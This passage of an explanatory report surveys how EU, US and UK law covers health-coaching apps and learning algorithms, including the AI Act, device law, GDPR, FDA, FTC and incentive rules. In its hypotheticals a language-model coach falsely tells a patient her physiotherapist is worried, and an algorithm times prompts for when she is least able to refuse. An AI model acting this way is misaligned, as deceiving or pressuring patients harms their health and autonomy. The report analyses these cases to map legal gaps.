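| Daily messages that make a patient feel guilty about missed walks | Possibly | Only if they damage her mental health | Probably not |
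| Pressure timed for bad nights, which gets heart patients to exercise through chest pain | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it seriously impairs their judgement |

The ban would not cover the first prompt even if it injured someone, because an honest reminder is not manipulation. Only other laws, such as those on medical devices, could apply to it.

### Vulnerable patients and medical treatment

The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The ban could cover Helen, who is 79, if a programme exploited a decline in her memory. It might also cover a man who is behind on his rent, since the European Commission accepts that temporary over-indebtedness can count as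 such a situation. A programme could break the ban if it exploited his debts by offering him $50 to keep walking despite chest pain.

Ruth's tiredness after a bad night would not count as a vulnerability under this ban, because it does not come from her age, a disability or her finances. The European Commission excludes loneliness for a similar reason, although exploiting loneliness may break the ban on manipulation. Offering a poor man $3 for a walk and a richer man $15 may be unfair, but it would probably be lawful under Article 5, because a smaller reward for a safe walk is unlikely to count as significant harm.

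The Act also allows for medical treatment. According to the European Commission, even subliminal techniques may be lawful in physical rehabilitation if the treatment follows medical standards and the law, including the requirement for explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. A clinic that wants to rely on this should describe the technique to Ruth and ask her to agree to it.

### When the app is a medical device

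Medical device law can apply to an unsafe programme even if it manipulates nobody. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Software for general fitness is not a medical device. An app for adults who want to walk more would therefore probably not be covered, but the same app sold to help people recover after a stent probably would be.

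A device's class then determines who checks it. Makers can certify most software in class I, the lowest class, themselves. A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must assess devices in higher classes. Rule 11 of the regulation places software in class IIa or above if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Ruth's programme would probably belong there if it adjusted a prescribed exercise plan. But a company might claim class I by arguing that a suggestion to walk to the end of the street doesn't inform a treatment decision.

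The class also affects the company's duties under the AI Act. AI in a medical device is "high-risk" if device law requires an outside assessment of the product, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The app would therefore be high-risk in class IIa, but not normally in class I.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. If the system continues to learn after launch, the maker must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs. Withdrawing support from patients because they have stopped responding could create such a loop. The maker can include planned changes in the first assessment, so that a weekly update does not need another assessment.

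These duties do not yet apply. The table gives the dates after the July 2026 amendment.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

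A system already on the market by the relevant high-risk date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to each type and model, so a company that launches in July 2028 could keep selling the same design afterwards. It is unclear whether weekly revisions to a learning algorithm could together count as a significant change. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could affect public hospitals.

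The duties may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of them it will limit where device law already gives equal protection. The July amendment went further for machinery by moving most of the AI requirements into machinery law. The law firm Morgan Lewis' review *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls it unfortunate that medical devices were not treated the same way.

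A separate reform could still change this. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise both device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the changes to Rule 11 are meant to avoid placing software in a higher class when it has little effect on patients. If the reform moved Ruth's app from class IIa to class I, the app would no longer need an outside assessment and would therefore lose its high-risk status.

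The European Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position on reforming the EU's medical device rules, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* (in German). The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such checks, but the worry is reasonable for software that keeps changing after launch. The reform is not yet law, and a progress report by the Council of the EU said that Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027.

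### Health data and automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. Ruth's heart rate and reported pain are clearly health data, and her step count becomes health data when a rehabilitation programme uses it to judge her recovery. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025) point out in *High-reward, high-risk technologies* that even facts loosely related to health, such as how much someone eats, can become sensitive when combined with others.

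The company needs a specific legal ground to use health data, such as Ruth's explicit consent or the provision of health care. It must state its purposes in advance and collect only the data it needs for them. If it collected her sleep data to track her recovery, it could not simply reuse them to find out when she is least able to refuse a prompt. Corfmat and colleagues note that such limits are hard to reconcile with deep learning, because developers often don't know beforehand which data will be useful. This difficulty is partly useful to patients, because it forces a company to explain why it wants a new kind of data.

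If the company relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. That supports an off switch for data collection as well as for prompts. A clinic may have to keep its medical records, but it would need another legal ground to continue tracking Ruth's sleep after she withdraws consent.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Ending Ruth's physiotherapy calls because an algorithm has labelled her disengaged might qualify, though sending a text at 8.30 rarely would. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a disengagement score could count even if a member of staff formally cancels the calls.

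Where Article 22 applies to health data, the company normally needs the patient's explicit consent, and she can demand that a person review the decision. She can also ask the company to correct inaccurate data, such as a record that she missed a dose she had in fact taken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending parts of the GDPR, including the rule on automated decisions.

### The American line between wellness and medicine

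The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but does not usually review general wellness products, which must pose little risk and be intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. Their makers may mention some chronic diseases, for example by saying that exercise may help people live well with heart disease. In January 2026 the FDA extended this policy to some non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as their makers do not intend them for diagnosing or managing disease.

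A claim that Ruth's programme treats heart disease would make it a device. Even then, the company might not need FDA approval. In its 2022 guidance on medical software, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk apps that coach people with conditions such as heart disease to exercise, or that use simple prompts to help them take medicines on schedule. Ruth's programme might fit that description, although the FDA was probably thinking of something simpler than an algorithm that learns when a patient is likely to comply.

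This policy could discourage a useful safety feature. If the company used software to interpret Ruth's chest pain or falling step count and decide whether she could safely exercise, the programme would look more like a device that needs review. A simpler app that ignored her symptoms might reach patients without review. The company could reduce the problem by using fixed questions and passing every worrying answer to a clinician, but regulators should make sure that including a symptom check is no more burdensome for a company than leaving one out.

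When the FDA does review learning software, the company can ask it to approve future changes in advance. Congress authorised these predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the company expects to make
- the method for making and testing each change
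- an assessment of the benefits and risks

For Ruth's programme, a plan might let the algorithm vary the chance of a prompt between 10% and 90%, as long as each new rule passes a safety test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn a walking app for low-risk patients into one that manages severe heart failure. It also should not switch the algorithm's reward from steps to app opens unless the plan covers that change.

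### Deceptive design and health data in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly, whether or not their products are medical devices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

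If a language-model coach tells Ruth that her physiotherapist is worried about her when nobody has said so, the FTC could treat the message as deceptive. A true message sent when she is most vulnerable is harder to challenge. The company may have manipulated Ruth, but it has told her nothing false, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury to call the practice unfair.

The FTC has also pursued companies that make subscriptions difficult to cancel. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. A paid health app that hid its cancellation option could face a similar case. However, the FTC's main powers generally do not cover non-profits, which include many American hospitals.

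In the United States, privacy protection also depends on who holds the data. Corfmat and colleagues note that the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers only certain organisations within the traditional health system. HIPAA protects Ruth's records if her clinic runs the programme, but usually not if she downloads the same app herself.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a Health Breach Notification Rule that requires many health apps to tell users about a breach, which includes sharing their data without permission. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of failing to report that it had shared users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google.

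Neither rule does much to limit persuasion by an organisation that holds the data lawfully. HIPAA lets a clinic use a patient's records for treatment without asking permission each time, so a clinic could use Ruth's sleep data to time its prompts if the prompts count as part of her care.

### Legal limits on incentives

American employers often use their health plans to reward staff for healthy behaviour. When a reward depends on meeting a health-related standard, federal rules generally cap it at 30% of the cost of covering the employee alone, or 50% for programmes to reduce tobacco use. If that coverage costs $9,000 a year, the 30% cap allows a reward of up to $2,700, enough to put considerable pressure on a low-paid worker.

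The rules offer some protection against unsafe exercise. If a plan rewards walking, it must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone whose medical condition makes walking unsafe or unreasonably difficult. If it rewards a result, such as a certain blood pressure, it must offer an alternative to everyone who misses the target. An employee with new chest pain could earn the reward in another way, but this protects her only if she knows about the alternative and asks for it before she walks.

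Different limits apply when Medicare or another federal programme pays for care. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully offer patients something of value to get them to use services that a federal programme funds. A related law restricts gifts that are likely to influence a Medicare or Medicaid patient's choice of provider. The health department's inspector general, who helps enforce both laws, has long accepted non-cash gifts worth up to $15 each and $75 a year in total.

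That allowance is too small for most contingency management programmes, which pay patients for verified abstinence from drugs. In a 2022 opinion, the inspector general told DynamiCare Health, which runs such a programme by smartphone, that it would not face penalties for paying patients up to $599 a year on a restricted debit card. The opinion protects only that arrangement, so other companies cannot rely on it. In January 2025 SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds many addiction services, raised the limit in programmes it supports from $75 to $750 per patient a year.

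Kickback rules are mainly meant to stop companies from paying to attract patients and then billing the government for unnecessary care. They do not address whether a payment might tempt a patient to hide a symptom, or whether a faulty sensor has made her lose a reward. They can also prevent effective treatment, because a programme may keep payments too low to work in order to stay safely within the law.

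### Medicare's payments for results

In December 2025 Medicare announced ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year payment model for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, with a planned start in July 2026. Organisations that join get regular payments for each patient, but earn the full amount only if enough patients reach health targets, such as lower blood pressure or less pain. The organisations can use apps, wearables and remote coaching, and Medicare does not pay for each message or call.

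This is a better incentive than paying for app opens, but the company still has a reason to press patients towards the target. The tracks for heart and metabolic conditions include cholesterol among their measures. If Helen stopped her statin after a proper conversation with her doctor, she could count against the company, much as she would against a Medicare Advantage plan.

ACCESS requires each organisation to enrol with Medicare, appoint a doctor to oversee clinical quality, follow privacy and device rules, and keep the patient's usual clinicians informed. Patients choose whether to take part, and Medicare plans to publish results adjusted for how ill each organisation's patients were. These safeguards make it harder for a software company to work without any clinical responsibility, but none of them limits how many prompts patients get or requires the company to count an informed refusal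 separately from a failure.

The FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot alongside ACCESS in which it may choose not to enforce some requirements for selected digital devices while their makers collect data on how well the devices work. The pilot could produce much-needed evidence from ordinary care, but some Medicare patients may use a device before the FDA has completed its usual review. Researchers therefore need to count injuries among those patients as carefully as improvements.

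### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The rules date from 2002 and place much software in the lowest risk class, which makers can certify themselves. The agency has said it plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor devices already in use.

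British data protection law remains close to the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the general limits on automated decisions but keeps stricter ones for decisions based on health data. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive practices. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches of this law without first going to court.

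### When an experiment needs ethics review

Suppose a university and a company each send 10,000 people a message about salt, choosing at random whether each person gets a gentle or an alarming version. The university has a federal grant and wants to publish what it learns, while the company wants more customers to renew their subscriptions.

In the United States, an ethics board would normally have to review the university's study before it began. The federal Common Rule applies to research on people if a participating federal agency funds or conducts it, and many universities extend the rule to their other studies. The board checks whether the risks are reasonable and how the researchers will obtain consent. Brief and harmless behavioural studies can qualify for an exemption, but a study that sends stroke warnings to people with high blood pressure for months might not be harmless enough.

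The company could run the same experiment without any review because it uses its own money, sells a wellness app and wants to improve its product rather than contribute to general knowledge. FDA rules would require review if the company were testing a medical device in a clinical trial, and a few states, including Maryland, apply federal standards to privately funded research. Where none of these rules applies, customers may have agreed only to the app's terms. A learning algorithm widens this gap in oversight because the experiment continues for as long as the algorithm tries different nudges to learn which work.

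The EU AI Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, so the European Commission accepts that laboratories may study manipulative techniques. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which have their own rules, including informed consent. The July 2026 amendment opened this testing scheme to high-risk medical devices. Clinical studies of medical devices also need ethics review. But if a company compares two messages in a fitness app that is neither a medical device nor high-risk, it has no general duty to consult an ethics committee. In the UK, studies that recruit patients through the NHS need ethics review, while a company's tests on its own customers usually do not.

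### Which harms the rules reach

| Harm | Rules most likely to reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from an unsafe prompt | Device law, product liability, the EU's ban on manipulation | A wellness app may get no check before launch |
| Hidden pressure without injury | GDPR limits on reusing data | The EU's ban on manipulation requires significant harm |
| Sharing health data without permission | GDPR, HIPAA, the FTC's rules | HIPAA does not cover most consumer apps |
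| Payment for unsafe behaviour | US rules on workplace wellness programmes | Kickback rules focus on buying patients |
| Burden | Ethics review, the right to withdraw consent | Almost no rule limits the number of prompts |
| Misread silence | GDPR rules on accuracy and automated decisions, device law | Patients may never learn how the system labelled them |

A 2024 EU directive on product liability lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective software, including for medically recognised damage to their mental health. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by following a faulty exercise prompt might have a claim, but being tired of notifications would not be enough.

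Of these risks, burden is the least covered by law. Four prompts a day could exhaust Ruth without deceiving her, injuring her or exposing her data. The FTC would probably conclude that she could avoid the problem by turning off notifications. An American telephone rule lets healthcare providers send certain automated texts without prior consent, but only one a day and three a week. That cap does not apply once a patient has agreed to more texts, and it does not cover app notifications. In a research study, an ethics board can object that a schedule is too demanding, but a paying customer has only the right to leave, and by then the programme may already have put her off exercise.

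When a system misinterprets missing data, the error is easier to address under the law, at least in Europe. If a patient's watch breaks and the clinic records that she has abandoned her treatment, she can ask for a correction. If software alone ends her support, she may be able to demand a human review. If the manufacturer claims that the system detects deterioration, medical device law requires the manufacturer to plan for missing data. In the United States, HIPAA lets patients ask a clinic to amend an inaccurate record, but no general federal law gives them a right to human review of an automated decision.

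A patient can't easily use these rights if she doesn't know that the system has misjudged her. Ruth cannot contest a disengagement score she has never seen, and if she is in hospital she is unlikely to ask why the calls have stopped. A rule requiring programmes to contact patients before reducing their support would protect her better than a right to complain afterwards.
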